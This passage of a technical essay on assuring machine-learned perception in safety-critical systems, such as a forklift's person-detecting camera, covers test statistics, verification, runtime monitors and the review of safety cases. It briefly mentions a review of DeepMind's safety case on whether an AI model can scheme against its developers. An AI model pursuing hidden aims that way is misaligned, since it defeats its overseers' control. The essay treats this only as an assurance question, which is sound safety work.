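The hourly rates for SIL and PL describe random hardware faults, which engineers can estimate by observing many identical parts. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards address its errors mainly through the development process, with stricter procedures for more critical functions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes the same division in aviation, where the software guidelines omit failure probabilities by design.

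A frozen network is software in this respect, since the same image always produces the same output. Pai nevertheless justifies giving it a failure probability, because nobody can predict which images it will receive. The probability is the total share of inputs that the network gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

Pr(failure) = sum over all inputs *x* of Pr(*x*) × (1 if the output for *x* is wrong, otherwise 0)

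This reasoning is sound, but the result depends on the warehouse as well as the network. The same network and hardware could have a very different miss rate in a warehouse with darker aisles. A maker that quotes PL d for its camera system therefore has to explain where the misperception rate comes from and which surroundings it applies to, because reliability data for the camera's electronics can't establish either.

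### Why a million images are not a million tests

If the camera takes ten images a second and each person stays in view for ten seconds, a million images come from only 10,000 encounters. Treating every image as a separate test would give an upper limit of about three misses in a million, but counting encounters gives three in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Even that limit may be too low if the same 40 employees walked past the truck all year in the same jackets.

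In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a vehicle's safety monitor as one test, rather than each camera or sensor sample. They warn that successive decisions may also depend on one another, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

The error from assuming that tests are independent can grow as testing continues. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares confidence calculated on this assumption with a more cautious figure that allows for doubt about it. The two are close at first, but after many tests the figure that assumes independence can be the most optimistic one compatible with the assessor's beliefs. More failure-free tests can eventually reduce the confidence that an assessor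 can justify, because a very long run of successes might be due either to a reliable system or to each test largely repeating the one before.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) identifies an exception for systems that might contain no faults. In its example, the assessor is 70% confident that a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor has no faults. Few assessors would be that confident that a neural network for recognising people has none.

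The maker also has to notice when the camera system misses someone. If that person steps out of the way, there is no collision and perhaps no record. If the truck stops, the log may not show whether it needed to stop. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, though the answer depends on their simulation. They also show that a log which doesn't distinguish missed hazards from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A forklift log should therefore record missed people and needless stops separately, not just collisions.

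### From a system target to a network's error rate

Developers usually measure a network's errors image by image, while safety targets apply to whole encounters. Pai shows how to connect the two for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A missing warning is only a minor hazard because the pilots are also watching for signs, so the safety assessment allows the sign detector to fail in two out of 10,000 taxi operations.

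The system examines 12 images during the approach and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each miss is independent and has probability *p*, the chance of failure is:

Pr(failure) = sum from *i* = 7 to 12 of C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12−*i*)

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The result reaches two in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the calculated failure rate to about one in 20,000. A network that misses the sign in one image in ten can therefore appear to meet a target 500 times stricter. Pai uses a deliberately pessimistic formula to calculate that testers need about 26,400 independent images to check the network's error rate to within 0.012.

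This argument is again weak because it assumes that the network's misses are independent from one image of a sign to the next. Suppose that one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, while it misses other signs in 9% of images. Its overall miss rate is 9.9%, which satisfies Pai's requirement. But the pilots get no warning at one sign in 100, which is 50 times the permitted failure rate.

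Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and says that engineers may use this model to set requirements but not to verify them. He also argues that the requirements meet the system target "by construction", which is true only within the model. The faded sign shows that a network could satisfy the image requirement and still fail the target badly. Testers should therefore also check complete approaches. By the 3/*r* rule, 15,000 independent approaches without a failure would support the target directly, however strongly the images are correlated.

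For the forklift, a rule that requires six detections in 12 images would allow the network to miss a person in about 5.5% of images and still miss only one person in a million, provided the misses were independent. A modern detector could easily meet that 5.5% target, but meeting it would be of little value if the misses fell mostly on the same few people, as SMIRK's fell mostly on the construction worker.

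### Rare situations and different warehouses

The 3/*r* calculation also holds only if conditions occur as often in testing as they will in use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of vehicles that stay on the same roads but move from autumn and winter into spring and summer. The list of permitted conditions might be the same for both periods, but the vehicles would meet dangerous situations at different rates. The operational design domain therefore needs to state how common each condition is as well as which conditions it includes.

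Suppose the forklifts complete 3 million encounters without a miss, and 1% of those encounters take place in poor light. Only 30,000 encounters then test the camera in poor light, which supports a limit of one miss in 10,000 for that condition. A second warehouse might have poor light in 20% of encounters. If the forklifts' miss rate in poor light were at that limit, they would miss about 20 people per million encounters in the second warehouse, despite their perfect record in the first.

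Rare situations cause a similar problem. If one encounter in 100,000 involves somebody lying on the floor, and the network never recognises a person lying down, those encounters alone produce ten misses per million hours, which is ten times the limit. Yet a test programme of 2,000 randomly chosen encounters would have only a 2% chance of including one.

*CUBICS* (2026) describes a method for estimating failure probability separately for each type of situation, so an assessor can see which situations have little evidence. The forklift's maker could then stage more encounters in poor light instead of collecting more ordinary daytime hours. The maker would still need reliable figures for how often each situation occurs, and could not estimate the risk of situations missing from its list. Wolny and colleagues identify the likelihood of safety-critical situations as a typical uncertainty for AI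 in machinery. The forklift's rate of one encounter an hour is an assumption, and if the real rate is five, there will be five times as many misses per hour.

### The limits that aviation ran into

American and European aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of an aircraft type, which means at most one per billion flight hours. By the 3/*r* rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

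Two papers from 1993 explained why testing could not demonstrate ultra-high reliability in software: Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain that engineers could not convincingly show that complex software was free of faults, and that a system could be much worse than required yet pass any test its maker could afford.

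Western civil aviation regulators responded by relying on development guidelines such as DO-178C instead of requiring a statistical demonstration for software. Bishop and colleagues prefer the approach of Britain's nuclear regulator, which asks for evidence of high-quality production and for independent checks that include statistical testing. They admit that this is easier in a nuclear plant, where there are several layers of protection, so no single system needs an extreme target. A system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands needs only about 3,000 demands without a failure to show that it meets its target.

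Neither solution applies straightforwardly to the forklift. Good development practice is weaker evidence of safety when the component is learned, and splitting the target between two detectors helps only if they don't miss the same people.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States led to roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour (Strigini, 2021).

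### What robotaxi mileage can support

The taxi company Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

This does not complete Kalra and Paddock's test, because the miles included a fatality. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a website aimed partly at lawyers, records a fatal collision in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved a driverless Waymo. Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair test must include this one. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Average American drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, which is too few for a strong comparison. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to reach a statistically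 significant result on fatalities.

Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare with human driving. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58). It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury (about 183 instead of 1,024) and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

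The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of earlier data in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Driverless car companies have had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

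The two analyses agree, which is reassuring, but they share some of their data. IIHS relied on mileage figures that Waymo supplied voluntarily, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Together these records are strong evidence that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where it operates. They provide little evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in those cities, or on freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes. Most of Waymo's analysis combines every software version the company has used, so the overall record could be good even if a recent version performs worse. Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough,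 and uses the crash record afterwards to check that process.

Crash rates also don't measure how often the driving system fails. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, likewise found that driverless cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor. Crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as when a car fails to see a cyclist but happens not to hit her. Waymo's figures therefore can't establish how often its perception system misses people, which is what the forklift's maker has to show for its camera.

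The maker could still use the method to support a different claim, that its truck is safer overall than human-driven forklifts. It would need accident records and operating hours for human-driven forklifts in similar warehouses so that it could compare injuries per hour. This comparison would support the "positive risk balance" that Kläs's group proposed, but only after the maker's trucks had been operating for some time.

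### Counting what the maker already knew

The 3/*r* rule leaves out whatever the maker knew about the truck before the test. Bayesian inference instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the assessor believes beforehand, and updates it as evidence comes in. Choosing the prior is difficult, because a distribution picked for mathematical convenience can add confidence that no evidence supports.

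Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk. The assessor commits only to a few statements they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits those statements. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a version for driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

For the forklift, suppose an assessor is 90% confident before the test that the miss rate is no more than a hundredth of the limit *r*. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above *r*, where the truck is unsafe but as hard as possible to catch. After *T* hours without a miss, the confidence that the truck meets the limit is:

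0.9e^(−0.01*rT*) / (0.9e^(−0.01*rT*) + 0.1e^(−*rT*))

This reaches 95% when *rT* is about 0.75. Instead of 3 million hours, the maker would need roughly 750,000, which 100 trucks could complete in under two years. The same assumption reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to the 69 million that Bishop and colleagues report.

However, most of the confidence comes from the prior. If the assessor starts at 50% instead of 90%, the trucks need 2.97 million hours and the method saves almost nothing. The prior is also a much stronger claim than the one under test, since the assessor must already be 90% sure that the camera system misses no more than one person in 100 million hours. Development records and analysis might justify that for a very simple program. It is hard to see what could justify it for the forklift's network before anyone has used it.

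### Claiming less and extending operation gradually

Bishop and colleagues ask how likely the fleet is to operate for a set period without a mishap, which is a more modest question than how often it will fail in the long term. An authority could use the answer to permit another few months of operation and then reassess.

In the simplest version, the assessor states only a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it does have faults, each demand (one encounter, for example) leads to a mishap with some unknown probability *q*. After a number of mishap-free demands *T*past, the chance of completing another *T*future without one is at least the lowest value, over all possible *q*, of:

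[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*T*past + *T*future)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*T*past]

With *P* at 92%, an assessor can have 95% confidence that the system will survive five times as much operation as it has already completed. At the least favourable *q*, a faulty system had a 69% chance of surviving the past period but only an 11% chance of surviving both the past and future periods. This is the worst case because smaller faults would do less damage in the future and larger ones would probably have shown up already.

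Bishop and colleagues apply this to a vehicle for a restricted site such as a factory or mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, and these 120 vehicle-months of experience support another 600 of operation. If the maker then adds ten vehicles a month, the growing fleet uses up those 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, that period never falls below 15.4 months. The maker can therefore limit the risk by controlling how quickly the fleet grows.

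The result again depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who is only 50% confident that the system is fault-free can extend past operation by a fifth at the same 95% confidence. Bishop and colleagues think a high prior is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment, such as a laser scanner that detects a fixed obstacle and applies the brakes, but they do not generally expect one for complex systems that depend on machine learning. For those systems, the assessor can instead start from a very low but non-zero failure rate. This works for a short initial period but needs further evidence as the fleet's mileage grows.

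A single mishap also removes all the confidence that this version of the method provides. That is reasonable during a small pilot, but a large fleet will eventually have mishaps even if it is acceptably safe. If the forklifts average exactly one missed person per million hours, 100 of them have a 33% chance of at least one miss in their first year. The vehicle and its use must also stay the same, and old hours may count for little after a software change. In one calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), 69 million fatality-free miles with the old version still left about 170 million to drive with the new one.

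A maker can also gather experience with the camera while something else protects people. The forklift could start with a certified laser scanner as its safety function and only log the camera's output. Each time the scanner detected a person the camera missed, the maker would learn about a camera failure that hurt nobody. Staff would still have to check a sample of the recordings, because the scanner and the camera could both miss the same person, such as someone standing on a raised platform above the scanner's beam.

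Alternatively, a human supervisor could accompany the truck and stop it when necessary. This reduces the risk only while the supervisor pays attention, and IIHS warns that monotonous supervision of partly automated cars leads to fatigue. The number of interventions is also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, in which a human driver took over, while the company kept updating its software. Disengagements may fall because the software has improved or because drivers have come to trust the car and intervene less.

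An accident-free stage is not enough to justify the next one, because the people near the first trucks may have been lucky. Each stage needs its own limit on risk and evidence that its safeguards can keep risk within that limit. Suppose 100 supervised forklifts complete 300,000 hours in nine months, and a careful review of the recordings finds no dangerous misses. The maker can then claim fewer than one miss in 100,000 hours, but the target rate is ten times lower. If the maker wants to remove the supervisors at that point, analysis of the network or other protection on the truck has to make up the factor of ten.

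## Can learned behaviour be verified, or must the rest of the system contain it?

To make up for what testing leaves unproven, engineers can try to prove mathematically that the network behaves correctly, or they can design the rest of the forklift so that the network's errors do no harm. Current proof methods can't show that a camera system detects people. At best they show that its output stays correct under small changes to particular images, so the forklift's maker has to rely mostly on the design of the rest of the forklift.

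### "Detect every person" is not a specification

Formal verification checks a program against a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The laser scanner's rule for cutting the drive is such a specification, so a tool can check that the code meets it at every distance inside the set zone.

Nobody can write "detect every person" in this form, because a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels consists of about 1.2 million numbers and no one knows how to state which combinations show a person. If someone did, the maker could program the rule directly instead of training a network. Locherer and colleagues point out that engineers also can't trace a requirement to one part of a network, because the behaviour behind it can't be separated from the rest. For example, no block of settings in the forklift's network deals only with crouching workers.

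Testing and monitoring need a specification too, a problem that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the "specification bottleneck". A test needs criteria for judging behaviour, and a monitor needs conditions it can check. Testers get round the problem by using images in which somebody has marked the people, but this works only for those images. The paper proposes having large general-purpose AI models draft requirements from regulations, incident reports and operating procedures for engineers to check. This might turn up a forgotten requirement about people on ladders, but it would not define which patterns of pixels count as a person on a ladder.

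There are partial substitutes. Pai describes work that derives requirements from image changes that don't affect human vision. If a person can still recognise a worker in a slightly blurred image, the network should too. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a "perception contract", which gives a set of permitted outputs *M*(*x*) for each true state *x* of the vehicle. The output *h*(*x*, *e*) of the perception system in surroundings *e* must always lie in that set:

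*h*(*x*, *e*) ∈ *M*(*x*)

For example, when a person is four metres ahead, the contract might allow the camera system to report any distance from 3.5 to 4.5 metres. Engineers can then prove that the truck stops in time for every permitted report, without analysing any images. But they still have to solve the original problem of showing that the network meets the contract in any lighting and whatever the person is wearing.

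### What a proof about a network covers

A verification tool takes a network, a bounded set of inputs and a property that the output must have. It tries to prove the property for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it, and it may run out of time before doing either.

Suppose a toy network receives the brightness of two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates:

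*h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.8)

score = *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *h*

A score of at least 0.1 means "person". In a known image of a person, *x*₁ is 0.6 and *x*₂ is 0.2, so the score is 0.4. The maker wants to prove that the network still detects this person if each pixel is up to 0.1 brighter or darker.

A quick method looks at each part of the score separately. Within these ranges, *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.2 and *h* is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0. That is too low to prove the property, but it is also too pessimistic, because the two extremes need different values of *x*₁. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases:

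- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 0.8, then *h* is 0 and the score is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at least 0.2.
- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is more than 0.8, the score is 0.8 − 2*x*₂, which is also at least 0.2.

The property therefore holds for every image in the range, which testing could not have shown because there are infinitely many such images. But if the same person stands in shadow and both pixels have a brightness of 0.3, the score is 0 and the network misses them. The proof is still correct, because that image lies outside the range.

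Each unit like *h* can double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce more than a billion. Good tools avoid most of the splitting by calculating tighter bounds. Even so, some of the original proofs for a 300-neuron aircraft network took days.

### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. The 2026 round had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows four of the problem sets, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

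| Network | Input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | Five numbers describing the aircraft's situation | The advice obeys given rules over whole ranges of situations |
| MetaRoom, which recognises indoor objects | Image of 32 by 56 pixels | The answer stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
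| A simplified YOLO object detector | Image of 52 by 52 pixels | The detector still finds the same object after small changes to the pixels |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 150,528 pixel values | The answer stays the same after small changes to between one and all of the values |

Verification is most useful for networks like ACAS Xu, whose inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can therefore write a rule for what the network should do when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. If the forklift used a small network to choose its speed from the distance to an obstacle and the weight of the load, the maker might be able to prove that it never chooses a speed too high to stop.

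The YOLO problems are closest to the forklift's camera system, but they simplify the task considerably. The team that proposed them also competes with its own tool. A full-sized detector typically takes images with about 150 times as many pixels as the competition's YOLO, which also has a much smaller network than the original. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, notes that formal verification is "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets". Some tools can handle larger networks by giving a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof, so their results are more like test results.

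Within these limits, the tools can settle many problems. The competition's 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in 2026, when second place went to vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

An assessor would need reason to trust the verifier as well as the network. The 2025 organisers counted 62 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The count rose to 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples. Most of these came from SobolBox, whose developer says its "proofs" are not strictly sound. α,β-CROWN had none in either count. The organisers also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated a property on one computer but not on another. A proof for the forklift should therefore account for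 the arithmetic of the forklift's onboard processor.

### Why robustness is not person detection

Most of the image problems concern robustness, meaning that the output doesn't change when the image changes slightly. A network that never reports a person is perfectly robust in this sense, so a proof of robustness is useful only around an image that the network already handles correctly. Somebody has to choose and label that image first.

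The permitted changes also differ from those that matter in a warehouse. When a worker crouches, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, so the new image lies far outside any range a tool could check around the old one. A forklift crossing a joint in the floor shakes its camera by much more than a hundredth of a millimetre. A network can also be robust but inaccurate. Two networks in the competition, which their designers made small enough to verify, classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

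One set of problems is meant to make the property more meaningful. It joins the network under test to a second network that generates road images from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The tool must then prove that the distance the first network estimates from the image matches the distance used to generate it. This is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The forklift's maker would have to show that a generator reproduces real aisles, jackets and shadows, which is as hard as showing that a simulator does.

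Robustness proofs could still support a small part of the forklift's safety case, such as the claim that ordinary sensor noise doesn't make the network miss a person it would otherwise detect, but they can't support the claim that the network detects people in the first place.

### Explanations find faults but do not show their absence

If nobody can specify the right behaviour, an assessor might at least ask why the network produced a particular output. A common explanation is a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If heat maps for the forklift's network highlight reflective jackets, the network may be detecting jackets rather than people. The maker then has a specific reason to doubt the detection claim, and the obvious next step is to test the network with people in ordinary clothes.

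Heat maps that highlight whole people would be much weaker evidence in the network's favour. They cover only the images someone examined, and the network may still miss a person who looks different from anyone in those images.

*AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises 15 interviews about explainable AI and certification with experts in Germany, who reached a similar view. They thought explanations can reveal errors such as biases, and sometimes found them useful for communication between specialists. But they did not think explanations could comprehensively answer the question "Is this AI model safe to use?" They also lacked guidance on which explanation method to use and when, and saw the growing complexity of AI systems as another obstacle.

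The experts objected that the quality of an explanation is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to assess objectively. That objection holds regardless of how many people were interviewed, although fifteen opinions don't measure how well explanation methods work. A safety case that relied on heat maps would need evidence that they were right, and there is no agreed way to provide it.

The experts were more hopeful about formal verification and systems designed to make decisions transparently. Fresz and colleagues also draw on a study with partners in the car, finance and food industries, who wanted specific tools and clear performance thresholds. Fresz and colleagues conclude that certification will rely mainly on examining how companies develop their AI, which gives only indirect evidence about a particular network.

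### Monitors that watch the network

A runtime monitor signals during operation when the network's output may be wrong, so that the truck can slow down or stop. Many monitors look for images unlike those the network was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends looking for gradual shifts in the data as well as single odd images. It also recommends monitoring the sensors, the flow of data and the network's response time.

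An image's unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether a detector has missed someone in it. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested several monitors on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. Each monitor rejected images in which it predicted that the detector had missed someone, and the researchers counted the people missed in the remaining images. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar images and kept that setting for bad-weather images.

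| Monitor | People missed, everyday photographs | People missed, rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Three unfamiliar-input detectors | 34.5–34.9% | 31.7–32.7% |
| The researchers' own monitor | 15.5% | 28.6% |

The detector's miss rates are high partly because the test is strict. It includes everyone marked in the photographs and counts a person as missed if the detector's box overlaps them too little. The comparison between monitors is more informative. The monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs barely helped on everyday photographs because the detector can miss someone in an ordinary scene. They can also reject images for the wrong reason, as SMIRK's check did with the construction worker.

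Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor on examples of the detector's successes and failures. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and rejects the image if the two do not match. Among accepted images, this reduced misses by 57% (a factor of about 2.3) on everyday photographs, which were familiar conditions, but by only 16% (a factor of about 1.2) in bad weather, which was unfamiliar. A forklift maker that needed a factor of ten could not get it from a monitor like this, especially in unfamiliar conditions, where the maker would need the monitor most.

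False alarms would also be a problem. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds. The maker could program the truck to stop only after five alarms in a row, but that takes half a second, and a truck moving at two metres a second travels a metre in that time. The researchers also haven't measured the delay from running two large networks on every image.

A monitor doesn't have to catch every missed detection. In the example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its tracking software remembers objects between images, so it loses the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The monitor therefore has to recognise a run of misses while there is still room to brake.

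Other monitors estimate how uncertain the network is. A network can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low, so Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine that estimate with measurements of light, rain, fog and speed, using a self-parking car as their example. They also use simulated drives to learn the limits within which the car can operate safely. An engineer should check such limits, because two published rules contradict each other. For the same light and fog, one excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while the other allows speeds above about 57 km/h unless the rain is very heavy, so 60 km/h on a dry day is excluded by one rule and allowed by the other.

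For the forklift, a simple light meter that slows the truck in dim aisles may be more useful than a sophisticated estimate. An assessor can test the meter, and the claim that the truck stops when the light leaves its stated range doesn't depend on the network.

### A simple channel that can overrule the network

The maker can go further by adding a second channel that is simple enough to verify and has authority over the brakes. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. The complex system drives until the simple one detects danger and takes over.

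Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply the idea to a self-driving car. Their simple channel uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a conventional algorithm that groups the measured points into obstacles. Earlier work had derived the conditions under which this algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle. An obstacle at distance *x* must have a height *y* of at least:

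*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose that on the forklift *k* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The system is then certain to detect, from three metres away, a person lying on the floor whose body rises 25 centimetres above it. If the truck takes half a second to react and then slows by two metres per second every second, it can stop within three metres from any speed up to about 2.6 metres per second, or 9 km/h. The maker can include and prove that limit in the safety case, which is impossible with the camera.

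To test their design, Bansal and colleagues made the learned system in a simulated car ignore a parked obstacle. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| With the lidar channel | None | 1 of 10 |
| With the lidar channel and learned lane detection | None | 7 of 10 |

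The lidar channel prevented every collision, but it also usually stopped the car for an obstacle that was not in its way. The third version reduces this problem by using the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are, and merely eases off the throttle when an obstacle is in the next lane. Safety standards normally forbid a verified channel from using such unverified information. The researchers argue that it is acceptable here because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent.

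The researchers use "independent" to mean that neither result feeds into the other, which doesn't make their errors statistically independent. Both results come from one learned model that processes the same sensor data, so glare could disrupt both at once. They accept that their guarantee does not apply if both fail, and that the risk may then be higher than if the lidar channel had ignored the lanes.

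The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the vehicle. The assumption about obstacles holds for much motorway driving but not in a warehouse, where people step out from behind racks. The forklift's maker would have to extend the proof to cover people walking towards the truck, perhaps by assuming a maximum walking speed and lowering the truck's speed to match.

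### When both channels fail together

Suppose the camera misses one person in 1,000 and the lidar also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in a million encounters:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses have a shared cause that defeats both, such as thick dust or a stack of pallets that hides the person. The chance that both channels miss someone is then:

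0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

The combined miss rate is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the two channels missed independently. Almost all of it comes from shared causes, so reducing the other misses or adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely help. The combined rate would stay below two in a million only if shared causes accounted for no more than about 0.1% of each channel's misses.

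Two networks trained on the same images are poor backups for each other, because it's possible that neither learned to recognise a crouching worker. Lidar and a camera are a better combination, since lidar works in the dark. But dark clothing can reflect too little laser light and also be hard to see in a dim image. The maker has to look for such shared causes of failure one by one, and can't claim that the sensors fail independently merely because they are different.

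Fleet data can show how much the lidar adds as a second channel. The relevant figure is the lidar's miss rate among people the camera missed, which may be far higher than its miss rate among all people. If the lidar detects all of 29 people the camera missed, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that it would detect at least nine in ten such people, reducing the number of missed people by at least a factor of ten. If the camera misses one person in 1,000, the fleet would need about 29,000 encounters to collect those 29 cases, and staff would have to find the misses in the recordings without relying on the lidar alone.

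A factor of 1,000 is much harder to show, because it takes about 3,000 camera misses. Collecting those takes about three million encounters, as many as the maker would need to test the pair of channels directly. A better camera makes the evidence slower to collect, because it misses less often. The maker can stage difficult scenes to produce more misses, but then has to show that the staged misses resemble those in real work.

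### What containment costs

The most obvious drawback is lost work. In the simulated car, even the routes the improved system completed took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. Needless stops can also be dangerous on a forklift. Hard braking may throw off the load, and staff who lose patience with the stops may look for a way to disable the protection.

A forklift also has to approach some obstacles, such as the pallets it picks up. The lidar channel detects objects but cannot identify them, so a truck that stopped for every object could never pick up a pallet. The maker could switch the channel off for the last metre, but a person may be standing beside the pallet. Letting the truck creep forward at a speed too low to injure anyone would be safer, but it would take longer. To approach pallets quickly and still stop for people, the truck has to tell them apart, which means relying on the learned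 component again.

Some tasks have no simple channel, because no short rule can check whether a network has overlooked a tumour in a scan or whether an AI note-taking tool has left out an allergy. Containment also requires a safe action to fall back on. A forklift can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a hospital can't simply withhold a diagnosis. In healthcare the second channel is often a clinician, who may miss the same faint tumour as the network or check less carefully after seeing its answer. The safety case then has to show how often the clinician catches the network's errors, which cannot be inferred from the clinician's accuracy when working alone.

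## How can an assessor tell a sound case from a persuasive one?

A well-written safety case can convince readers of something false, and a correct one can be clumsily written. In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?*, safety-case specialist Bloomfield (2025) asked, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" An assessor therefore needs a better test than whether the case is convincing, such as whether the maker could have produced the same evidence if the claim were false.

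### What the assessor checks

According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the GSN standard still uses a four-stage review that Kelly proposed in 2007. The assessor first works out what the argument is, then checks its form, for example whether every claim has support. In the third stage, the assessor checks whether the author has stated enough for anyone to judge the argument. The assessor tries to defeat the argument only in the fourth stage.

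Assessors can easily run out of time before the fourth stage. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search through that much material to find the argument tend to comment on its presentation instead of its reasoning. People who write safety cases also tend to forget that the reviewer knows the system less well than they do.

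*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review that did reach the fourth stage. Google DeepMind's case concerned whether an AI model can scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, reasoning steps without a justification, and unresolved doubts. Two of them each examined every element of a separate branch, then criticised each other's work. A notified body could review the forklift's case this way with only two people.

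### A flawed argument about the forklift

Suppose the forklift's maker submits this argument:

**The camera system is safe for use in the warehouse, because:**

1. It detected the person in all 2,000 staged crossings.
2. Its hardware meets PL d.
3. A runtime monitor stops the truck when the network is uncertain.
4. A hazard workshop found no other way for the camera system to cause harm.

All four statements could be true and the truck could still be dangerous.

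| Part of the argument | Fault |
|---|---|
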